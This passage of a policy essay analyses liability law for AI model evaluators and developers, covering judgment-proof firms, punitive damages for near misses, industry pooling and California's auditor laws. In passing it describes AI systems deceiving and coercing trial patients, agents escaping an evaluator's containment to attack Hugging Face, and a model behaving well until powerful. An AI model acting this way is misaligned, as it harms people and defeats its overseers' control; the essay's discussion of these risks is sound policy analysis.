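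If the evaluator skips the thorough test, harm follows 2% of the time, but in half of those cases the thorough test would have missed the danger too. With the change, the evaluator therefore expects to pay 1% of its assets for carelessness instead of 2%, which doubles the threshold under negligence to $20 million. Strict liability is now slightly better, with a threshold of $19.8 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* traces this difference to the subsidy. A firm is less likely to pay damages under negligence, so a dollar it spends on care is less likely to be one it would have lost anyway.

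The $200,000 gap between the two rules is too small to matter, but negligence has lost its whole $10 million advantage. This assumes that courts can work out which accidents the evaluator's carelessness caused. If a court instead applies the more-likely-than-not standard strictly, the patients recover nothing, and even a very rich evaluator has no financial reason under negligence to run the thorough test.

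Strict liability can also fail to encourage precautions that limit the size of the harm. Suppose the evaluator could spend $200,000 on continuing to test a model after its release. The chance of harm would remain 2%, but earlier detection of the attack would cut the loss from $50 million to $20 million, reducing the average harm by $600,000. Either loss would bankrupt an evaluator with $5 million, so strict liability gives it no reason to spend anything on testing after release. The evaluator would need $30 million to break even on the spending, even though $20 million would cover the smaller loss.

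Poorer injurers aren't always more careless, because attitudes to risk also affect how much care people take. In Friehe's example with a harm of 10 units, people with assets of 9 to 10 units take more care than people with 15.6 or more. The richer people can afford the loss, and a given loss hurts them less as their wealth grows. But this reversal happens among people whose assets are close to the harm, unlike those of an evaluator with $5 million that faces a loss of $50 million.

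### Too many risky jobs and too little insurance

Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes on dangerous work at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility counts only the $100 million it could lose, so it may build a plant that society would be better off without. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant is running.

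Strict liability can also change which evaluators take the work. A firm with $50 million that runs the thorough test expects to spend $200,000 on the test and $500,000 on damages, so it will turn down a job that pays $500,000. The evaluator with $5 million runs the ordinary test, expects to lose $100,000 in court, and accepts. The rule thus drives away the firm that would have done the better test and could have paid the patients. Developers would be left with cheaper evaluators that have fewer assets at risk.

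A negligence rule doesn't drive the richer firm away, since a firm that takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. But as Shavell pointed out, this leads careful firms to do more of a risky activity than they should, however much money they have.

A firm with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance, even though insurance would give victims someone else to collect from. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on other people. For the evaluator, full cover against a 2% chance of a $50 million loss would cost $1 million at a fair price, and 90% of that would protect the patients instead of the evaluator. Without insurance, the evaluator's expected loss is only $100,000.

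In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm never buys liability insurance. A risk-averse one buys it under strict liability only if its assets exceed a critical level. Under negligence, nobody buys it because taking due care is cheaper, although Shavell accepts that injurers might buy some if courts made mistakes about who had been careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), on insuring frontier AI, concludes that lawmakers would have to make insurance compulsory, since firms won't pay to insure against a liability to which they are practically immune. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares compulsory insurance with requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets.

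### Firms that arrange to have nothing to lose

The models so far treat a firm's assets as given, but owners can also move assets out of reach before anyone sues. Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many of the people who won in court could collect little. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how the taxi owners had protected themselves. Most of the 12,000 cabs had minimal insurance. The most valuable asset was the medallion, the licence to operate a cab, which was worth about $275,000. Owners often borrowed so heavily against their medallions that a victim who seized one would get almost nothing. Owners of large fleets also split them into many small companies with two or three medallions each.

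Che and Spier built a model to find out whether this kind of borrowing makes accidents more likely. In their example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and earns $200 from driving. There is a 20% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. Taking care costs the entrepreneur $18 of effort and lowers that chance to 10%, which is well worth it because it reduces expected harm by $100.

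If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it is certain to get its $300 back and charges no interest. The entrepreneur can lose $200 in an accident, so care saves the entrepreneur $20 on average and is worth its $18 cost. If the law instead let accident victims collect before the lender, the lender would lose its money after an accident and would charge about 11% interest to make up for it. The entrepreneur would then have only $167 to lose, so care would save $16.70 on average and would not be worth its cost. Making the lender liable for the victims' losses would be worse, since interest would rise to about 30% and leave the entrepreneur with only $111 at stake.

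So secured debt can make accidents less likely, even though it leaves victims with less money. This holds only if the entrepreneur borrows no more than $300. Without a limit on borrowing, the entrepreneur would also borrow against the $200 of earnings, spend or hide the cash, and have no reason to take care. Che and Spier therefore propose that lenders should be paid before victims only up to a fixed limit, and that anyone who lends beyond it should be paid after them.

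Splitting up a company can remove the threat of liability without any borrowing. For example, a consulting firm with $40 million that tests AI models would run the thorough test under both strict liability and Shavell's version of negligence. If it moved its testing business into a subsidiary with $5 million, and courts treated the subsidiary as a separate company, neither rule would give it a financial reason to run the test. Courts often respect such arrangements. In *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi fleet was divided into ten corporations with two cabs each, and the court held that the corporations' lack of money was not enough by itself to make their owner liable.

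It is harder to say how often companies move risky work into small firms to avoid liability. Che and Spier cite a 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins, who attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations between 1967 and 1980 to large companies doing this. Later research had mixed results. One study found that the oil industry responded to greater liability by becoming more integrated overall, the opposite of what Ringleb and Wiggins would predict. Companies also have many other reasons to set up subsidiaries, so a count of small firms doesn't show how many were created to avoid liability.

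### Defendants whom nobody sues

An evaluator may also escape liability because its victims never sue, or sue and lose for lack of evidence. Many economists treated this as the same problem as having too little money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan instead reserve "judgment proof" for an injurer who can pay only up to a limit, and call an injurer who pays only some of the time a "disappearing defendant".

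In Shavell's basic model, limited assets and a chance of escaping liability have identical effects on the incentive to take care. An evaluator that can pay only $5 million of a $50 million loss has the same incentive as one that can pay in full but is successfully sued only one time in ten. The effects multiply when both problems are present. If the evaluator with $5 million also has only a one in four chance of being held liable, the expected liability it avoids by running the thorough test under strict liability falls from $50,000 to $12,500.

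A low chance of liability also weakens rich firms' incentive to test. If that chance is again one in four, strict liability never makes the $200,000 test worthwhile for a harm of $50 million, because the test reduces any firm's expected liability by at most $125,000. Shavell's version of negligence would make the test worthwhile for firms with at least $40 million in assets, compared with $10 million when liability is certain.

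The two problems need different remedies. If courts hold an injurer liable only one time in four, they can in theory compensate by awarding four times the harm, which is one argument for punitive damages. A firm with $200 million would then have the right incentive. The evaluator with $5 million would have the same incentive as before, because it already could not pay $50 million.

Both problems are likely to affect AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, partly because developers don't publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that develop models, those that build applications on them, and the people who use them. In the hospital case, the patients would have to work through all of these parties before reaching the evaluator.

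Both problems already occur together in AI legal advice services, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026). Many providers are young companies with limited funds, so they could not pay for all the harm that bad advice might do. Their terms of service also often limit their liability, and their customers, who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer, would struggle to bring a difficult lawsuit.

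Victims may not sue a defendant that has too little money. Miceli and Segerson assume that an injurer pays its own lawyers before its victims collect anything, and that victims sue only if what remains is more than their own legal costs. Suppose the evaluator would spend $2 million of its $5 million defending itself, and the patients would have to spend $3 million to win. They would recover $3 million at most, so suing would gain them nothing. The evaluator would keep its $5 million, and liability would give it no reason to run the thorough test.

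## Can liability still discipline the AI developers themselves?

The hospital patients would gain little by suing the evaluator, but the developer that released the model has far more money. If courts could make the developer pay, it would have its own reason to test thoroughly and to hire an evaluator that does the same. Tuch regards gatekeeper liability as a supplement to direct liability, so the case for suing evaluators depends on how far developers' liability falls short.

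### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it prepared to list its shares in late 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus. *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (Protos, 2026) reported an expected price that valued the company at over $1 trillion, and net proceeds of up to about $117 billion, which would bring the money on hand to as much as about $248 billion. OpenAI, still private, was trying in October to raise money at a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, according to *The AI Landscape* (2026), a newsletter relaying the Financial Times.

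A company's $1 trillion valuation does not mean that victims could collect $1 trillion from it. The valuation is a guess about future profits, and it can change fast. After Anthropic disclosed some financial details, some investors cut their valuations of it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). News that its model had caused a disaster would presumably lower its valuation more. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In a bankruptcy, the suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever remained.

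Deterrence depends on what the owners would lose, and an AI company's shares may be worth several times its liquidation value. Shareholders would lose the whole value of those shares in a bankruptcy, so the threat keeps growing until the judgment reaches the company's market value. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is therefore too pessimistic about such companies when he argues that judgments above liquidation value "deter nothing" (Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

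The table applies the reasoning of Shavell's model to a developer worth $1 trillion, assuming strict liability and courts that always identify who caused the harm. It shows how much each party should be willing to spend to cut the chance of a harm by one percentage point.

| Harm | Worth to society | Worth to the developer | Worth to the invented evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the hospital attack) | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
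| $125 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion | $50,000 |
| $16 trillion | $160 billion | $10 billion | $50,000 |

The $125 billion and $16 trillion figures are estimates of the damage from Hurricane Katrina and of what COVID-19 cost the United States. Both Weil and Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, use the pandemic as a yardstick for an AI catastrophe. Even for a loss that large, the developer has 200,000 times as much incentive to be careful as the evaluator, though only a sixteenth of the incentive it should have.

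The people who make the decisions may have less at stake than the shareholders as a group. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters but own a much smaller share of the company. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the IPO, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A later judgment against the company could not ordinarily reach that money. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so there is little reason to suspect that they are selling to escape liability.

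### Payable, ruinous and beyond the courts

After a harm like the hospital attack, the developer could afford to pay damages, but the patients would first have to prove negligence. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that this is extremely difficult under current American law, because the patients would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not releasing the model does not count. It proposes that courts or legislatures apply strict liability instead.

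In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, disagrees about the law. He points to *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone. A court could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He also finds that judges often relax the proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may find that the act caused it. The hospital patients could use this argument to show causation even though better testing would have prevented only half of such attacks.

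A loss on the scale of COVID-19 would bankrupt any developer, and $248 billion would cover less than two cents of each dollar of victims' losses. Ramakrishnan applies Shavell's argument for negligence liability to a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the damage would be $5 trillion from the more profitable release and $1 trillion from the more cautious one. Either catastrophe would bankrupt the developer under strict liability, so only negligence gives it a reason to choose the cautious release. Under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyers could tell its managers that good testing offers some protection from bankruptcy.

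Such a developer may also become more reckless after the disaster, while the lawsuits are pending. If it expects the judgment to bankrupt it, another catastrophe can cost it nothing more, and a new and riskier model might earn enough to save it. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection and thinks negligence liability would only partly reduce it.

Nobody could sue after human extinction or a loss of control to AI systems. Neither liability rule helps with these more extreme harms, however much a developer has in assets or insurance.

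### Charging for the near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for these catastrophes before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a larger danger, the court would add punitive damages, beyond what the victim lost, to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces patients, some of whom fall ill. Their lawsuits are ordinary, but the system has shown that it will harm people to complete its task.

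Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm, when the developer makes its decision, from catastrophes for which no court could make it pay. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, E_P is 1. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

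Suppose a lapse in containment carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a $100 million incident. N is then $1 billion (1/1,000 × $1 trillion) and C_T is $10 million (1/10 × $100 million). Because there is only one kind of incident, E_P and E_A are equal and cancel out. If the incident happens, the award is $1 billion × ($100 million / $10 million), or $10 billion. The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of paying it, so its expected payment is $1 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. Anthropic could pay $10 billion from the money it has on hand. If the developer could itself pay $250 billion of the catastrophic loss, N should cover only the rest, and the award would fall to $7.5 billion.

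The developer can't reduce its expected payment just by suppressing small accidents. If it halved the chance of the incident but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the award would double to $20 billion and the expected payment would stay at $1 billion. But the rarer the incident, the larger the award. It would be $100 billion for an incident with a 1 in 100 chance and $1 trillion for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Once the award exceeds what the developer can pay, the judgment-proof problem returns in the lawsuit meant to solve it. A small developer would reach this point much sooner, since one with $5 billion could not pay even the original award.

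The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would be $1 billion, and if it were 1 in 100, $100 billion. Weil would have evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research estimate how likely a system is to be capable of each route to catastrophe, and how likely it would be to take that route if it could. The sum over all the routes would be a lower limit for N. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he replies to doubters that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, at least implicitly. This is true, but a regulator can demand better containment based on a rough estimate, whereas a tenfold error in the probability changes the award tenfold.

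American law would also have to change a good deal. Weil accepts that punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. At nine times, the developer would pay $900 million per incident, or $90 million on average, to cover a risk worth $1 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, who would suffer nearly all of the $1 trillion in harm. A legislature could try a fine payable to the government instead, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

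Even a perfect formula would work only if small and large harms have the same causes. Weil argues that they largely do, because tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring protect against both. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, which involved weakened safeguards and breached containment. His argument is persuasive for AI agents that escape from tests, but less so for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage, because such a system might cause no small incident for a court to punish. In a comment on his own proposal, Weil concedes that it would not work very well if developers expected such warning incidents to be rare. He also acknowledges the danger that developers would focus on eliminating the warnings.

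The formula guards against this less than it appears to. The ratio E_P / E_A gives more money to plaintiffs whose injuries are closely linked to the catastrophic risk, and less to others. If every kind of injury is only weakly linked to that risk, the ratios still average out to 1 and the developer pays the full $1 billion. The developer could then avoid paying it by preventing injuries that have little to do with the catastrophe.

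### Pooling the developers

Another way to deal with ruinous harms is to have more companies help pay each judgment. American nuclear power has worked this way for decades. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which required operators to carry insurance and promised government help with damages above that coverage. The original insurance was only $50 million to $65 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). Congress later replaced most of the government's share with charges on the industry.

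Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every commercial reactor owner in the country owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year, regardless of who caused the accident. With about 95 reactors and a 5% surcharge, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped there, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm, but they suggest that a similar one could encourage AI developers to adopt strict safety practices voluntarily.

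Applying the nuclear liability cap to the largest AI developers would be a mistake. The nuclear pool holds about an eighth of what Anthropic alone has on hand, so a cap of that size would reduce the company's incentive to be careful.

Friedman proposes keeping the pool but removing the cap. If a developer caused a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, each in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula could estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the funds that American insurers pay into so that a failed insurer's customers still get paid.

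Suppose five developers can each pay $200 billion, and one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. If the loss occurred, the victims would receive $200 billion without a pool and the full $1 trillion with one. The pool would give each of the other four developers an expected loss of $200 million from their rival's risk, so they would have a reason to pay for inspections of that developer or give it their safety tools. The risky developer would lose $200 billion with or without the pool, so its own incentive would change only if the others put pressure on it.

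Friedman designed it this way because the responsible developer would have less reason to be careful if the others started paying before it ran out of money. He still considers earlier payment for cases where the failing company is close to an important safety discovery or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its technology, and suggests that the company could repay the others over time.

The proposal depends on rivals being able to inspect each other. Reactor operators set up a body to do this after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, but they mostly sold electricity in different regions. AI developers compete directly, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could help competitors. Developers would probably need outside evaluators to inspect them instead. Friedman expects agreements on third-party audits and would exempt those agreements from competition law if necessary.

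A pool of a few AI developers would also be least able to pay when victims needed it, because one catastrophe would lower the value of every developer in it. With $1 trillion between them, the five developers could pay only about 6% of a loss like COVID-19. Weil supports pooling but expects it to increase the largest harm developers could pay for by less than tenfold.

### When a test becomes evidence against the developer

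Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument is that liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' dangers, even for the harms it reaches most easily. Such an investigation creates documents that a plaintiff can use to prove causation. The documents may also show that the developer knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive to avoid investigating. Ramakrishnan thinks the effect is worse for AI, because drug and car makers face regulators who demand tests, and because society depends on AI developers themselves to discover the risks.

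Testing a model can increase a developer's expected liability even when it makes the model safer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. If the developer hasn't tested it, the victims would have a 1 in 5 chance of winning in court, so the developer expects to pay $2 million. If the developer tests the model, finds the problem and partly fixes it, the chance of harm falls to 5%. But the test results raise the victims' chance of winning to 4 in 5, so the developer expects to pay $4 million.

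But testing is also evidence of care, and in lawsuits over chatbots both sides already rely on it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who killed himself allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Ramakrishnan accepts that diligence can help a defendant but doubts that this outweighs the danger of creating evidence that plaintiffs can use.

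Ramakrishnan argues that even strict liability would leave the developer with a reason to avoid evidence of causation. Victims would no longer need to prove what the developer knew, but they would still have to prove that it caused the harm. The developer might even prefer to release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because victims would then struggle to show which model the attacker had used.

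The better reply is to increase the liability that developers can expect if they don't test. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt, would require developers to keep records of their safety testing for at least six years after release. If a developer can't produce them, the court may assume that they would have been unfavorable to the developer. Suppose this raises the victims' chance of winning against a developer without test results to 4 in 5. Not testing would then cost the developer $8 million on average, while testing would cost $4 million plus the price of the test.

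Because a developer could still run an easy test and keep excellent records of it, the bill directs courts to consider the scope, rigour and independence of the testing. Ramakrishnan suggests similar measures, including extra damages against developers that failed to hire competent independent investigators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. He doubts that any such change could fully offset the incentives that liability creates, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before any harm occurs.

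### Could the model bill reach an evaluator?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants frontier models to count as products and their developers as manufacturers. Under its proposal, a developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them, who would then have to recover the others' shares.

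Joint liability could bring in much richer defendants. Under the bill, a company that hosts a model for customers is a distributor, and Amazon and Google both sell access to Anthropic's models. They could have to pay a judgment that Anthropic couldn't, provided that their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

Evaluators are not listed as liable parties, but the definition of a deployer includes anyone who "uses" or "operates" a frontier model, even for their own purposes. An evaluator does both when it runs a test. If the model broke out of the evaluator's systems and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the victim could argue that the evaluator had deployed a defective model in an unsafe configuration. The argument looks strong because joint liability covers anyone whose acts in deploying a model contributed to the configuration that caused the harm.

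Suppose the attack did $100 million of damage and the court assigned 20% of it to the evaluator. The victim could collect everything from the developer, which could then claim $20 million from an evaluator that has only $5 million. The developer would bear the missing $15 million, which would give it a reason to check the evaluator's containment measures before handing over the model.

The hospital patients would have a much weaker claim against the evaluator under the bill. The evaluator used the model months before the attack, and that use did not hurt them. Its report might have encouraged the developer to release the model, but it did not change the model's capabilities or how anyone deployed it. Covering a mistaken report would require a very broad reading of the bill's definition of a deployer. The patients would keep any claim they have under ordinary negligence law, because the bill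 leaves existing claims in place.

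## Do AI evaluators meet the conditions for gatekeeper liability?

The hospital patients would have a weak claim against the evaluator even under a bill written to make AI developers pay. Whether lawmakers should strengthen it depends on how far evaluators meet Kraakman's four conditions, which concern penalties on the wrongdoer, private incentives, reliability and the cost of detection. That depends partly on who does the testing, because government institutes, non-profits such as METR and fee-charging auditors have different things to lose.

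### Are penalties on the developer enough?

Kraakman's deterrence condition concerns the wrongdoer, so the answer is the same for every kind of evaluator. Under California law, a risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. A leading developer could therefore pay for harm at the lower end of the state's definition, and its main protection from liability is the difficulty of proving negligence and causation.

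In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out, a test of how far existing law reaches. If he wins, the argument for suing evaluators over harms of this size gets weaker, because a second and much poorer defendant would add little except legal costs. The condition is easier to meet when the loss exceeds everything the developer is worth, or when the developer is small. A start-up with $50 million that causes a $1 billion loss can pay five cents on the dollar, the same share the hypothetical evaluator could pay the hospital patients.

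The word "misconduct" also fits AI awkwardly. An executive who falsifies accounts knows they are false, and the auditor's refusal to sign threatens someone who wants to deceive. An AI developer, however, may sincerely believe that its dangerous model is safe. That developer needs information more than a threat, and it will act on a good evaluation even if nobody can force it to. Gatekeeper liability matters for a developer that has seen or suspects a bad result but wants to release the model anyway because a rival is about to release its own.

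### What does a lax evaluator lose?

METR earns no money from a lenient report, but it could lose access if it publishes a harsh one. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. That pressure probably affects what an evaluator publishes more than how hard it looks for dangers. Damages for missing a danger would do little to reduce this effect, because a report can mention every danger and still understate them all.

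A government institute has no clients or fees to protect, but it may hesitate to embarrass a company that its ministers want to attract. Where the law gives it no right to test a model, it also depends on the developer's cooperation as much as METR does. Damages are a poor fit for such an institute because taxpayers would pay them. Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, also finds that claims against European states that use public bodies as certifiers are rarely available in practice.

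Paid auditors fit the condition best. Langenbucher compares auditors of company accounts with what she calls AI gatekeepers, private organisations that monitor compliance for companies that build or use AI. These include large accounting and law firms, start-ups such as Credo AI and BABL AI, and publicly accredited bodies such as Germany's TÜV inspection companies. Her comparison therefore fits compliance audits better than it fits METR's capability tests.

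She points out that reputation restrains only firms that have one to protect, so a start-up may find it rational to please its clients. The audit firm with 100 clients in the earlier example refused to approve false accounts because discovery would drive away 50 of them. A newcomer might have only three clients, each worth $200,000 a year in profit, one of which wants a false clearance. If it refuses, it loses $200,000. If it agrees, it faces a 10% chance of being discovered and losing the other two clients, worth $400,000, so its expected loss is only $40,000 and it agrees. An established firm has more to lose, but Langenbucher notes that it may also sell consulting to the companies it audits, which is the conflict that Coffee blamed for the accounting scandals.

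Clients' reasons for hiring an auditor also weaken their incentive to choose a strict one. According to Langenbucher, companies that don't have to hire an auditor may do so to reassure investors, satisfy an insurer, or build a file for use in court. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, judges must presume a defect or a causal link when proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant, and good documentation helps the company rebut that presumption. Until something goes wrong, a lenient report serves most of these purposes as well as a strict one.

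### Does a refusal stop a release?

For most AI models, no law gives an evaluator the power that compulsory audits give a listed company's auditor.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that made California the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors, independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor. Under the enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company doesn't have to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in the state. A developer can therefore release a model even if an IVO has told it the model is dangerous.

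The register may not cover the tests that matter most. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That would include checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California makes it publish, but probably not whether its model can help an amateur break into computer networks, unless some law required the developer to run that test.

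Summaries of the two laws disagree about when the register opens. The legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives a deadline of 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Newsom's executive order of 18 September set an earlier deadline for the register, which the Mondaq summary gives as 1 May 2027 in one place and 1 December 2027 in another. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) assigns the May date to the criteria for IVOs, which the statute required only by January 2028, and the December date to the register. This reading is more likely. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, since a governor's order can't amend a statute.

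SB 813 addresses some of the pressures on evaluators. Under the criteria the state must consider, an IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result, and it must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. It is unclear how the dependence criterion would apply to an evaluator that runs its tests on $400,000 of the developer's free credits. The state must also write procedures for suspending IVOs and consider cybersecurity lapses among the grounds for suspension, so an incident like the theft of METR's access key could put an evaluator's status at risk.

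The legislature weakened AB 1405's rule on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a much better salary at the developer has a reason to be lenient, and limits on fees will not remove it.

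#### The November recommendations

The executive order also told officials to recommend stronger measures by 16 November, but it did not immediately require AI companies to install a shutdown mechanism, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). One proposal under study was to put IVOs inside the frontier laboratories. The recommendations appeared in a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, which Newsom presented two days later, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), relaying the Anadolu news agency.

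Under the plan, companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise.

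State officials, however, could order a model shut down immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would have to obey while it challenged the order in court. An IVO would therefore be more like a whistleblower with a duty to speak than like Kraakman's gatekeeper, because it would have to persuade an official to act, with evidence strong enough to satisfy a judge. A finding such as "this model might help an amateur attack a hospital" might well not show an imminent catastrophe.

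None of this is law yet. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement did not mention mandatory testing.

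#### Europe, New York and Washington

The EU's AI Act comes closer to creating a gate, though not for frontier models. Notified bodies are organisations that an EU state has designated to assess products against EU safety law. For a medical device or machine that already needs an outside assessment, the notified body will also check the AI inside it. For most other uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, the company may assess its own system. The exception is certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose makers need a notified body if they don't fully apply official technical standards or if none exist. Early drafts would have made outside assessment much more common. Langenbucher attributes the change to lawmakers' reluctance to make member states build up notified bodies in a rush.

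Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, but the notified-body procedure applies to AI systems, meaning products built around a model, not to the model itself. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed even the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028.

New York City requires an outside bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the law sets no score that a tool must reach. New York State's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers from January 2027, relies on a state office to monitor them and on the attorney general to sue them. Langenbucher found no federal statute aimed specifically at AI as of May 2026, and no federal agency that required an outside gatekeeper.

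Washington has a voluntary accord in which tech companies agreed to police themselves, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The terms include an external auditor, but nobody can enforce them in court. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic has since given six METR employees deep access, which will help them find problems but doesn't let them veto a release. Companies can also withdraw from their pledges.

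| Rule | Outside check required? | Effect of a refusal or bad result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | None, though a court may hear about the audit later |
| California's November recommendations (not law) | Yes, from training to deployment | State officials may order a shutdown in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | No | The company can assess itself instead |
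| EU AI Act, biometric systems that don't fully follow official standards | Yes | No certificate, so no lawful sale in the EU |
| New York City hiring tools | Yes | No pass mark |
| White House accord | By voluntary promise | No legal effect |

Langenbucher expects market pressure to fill some of the gaps in the law. Investors and business customers can't see inside an AI system, so they may insist on an outside check, and a company that refused would look as if it had something to hide. This is plausible for a bank buying a credit-scoring tool. She thinks the pressure is weaker for consumer products, because a company can find it cheaper to sell a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit. The hospital patients are in an even weaker position, since they bought nothing and had no business to take elsewhere.

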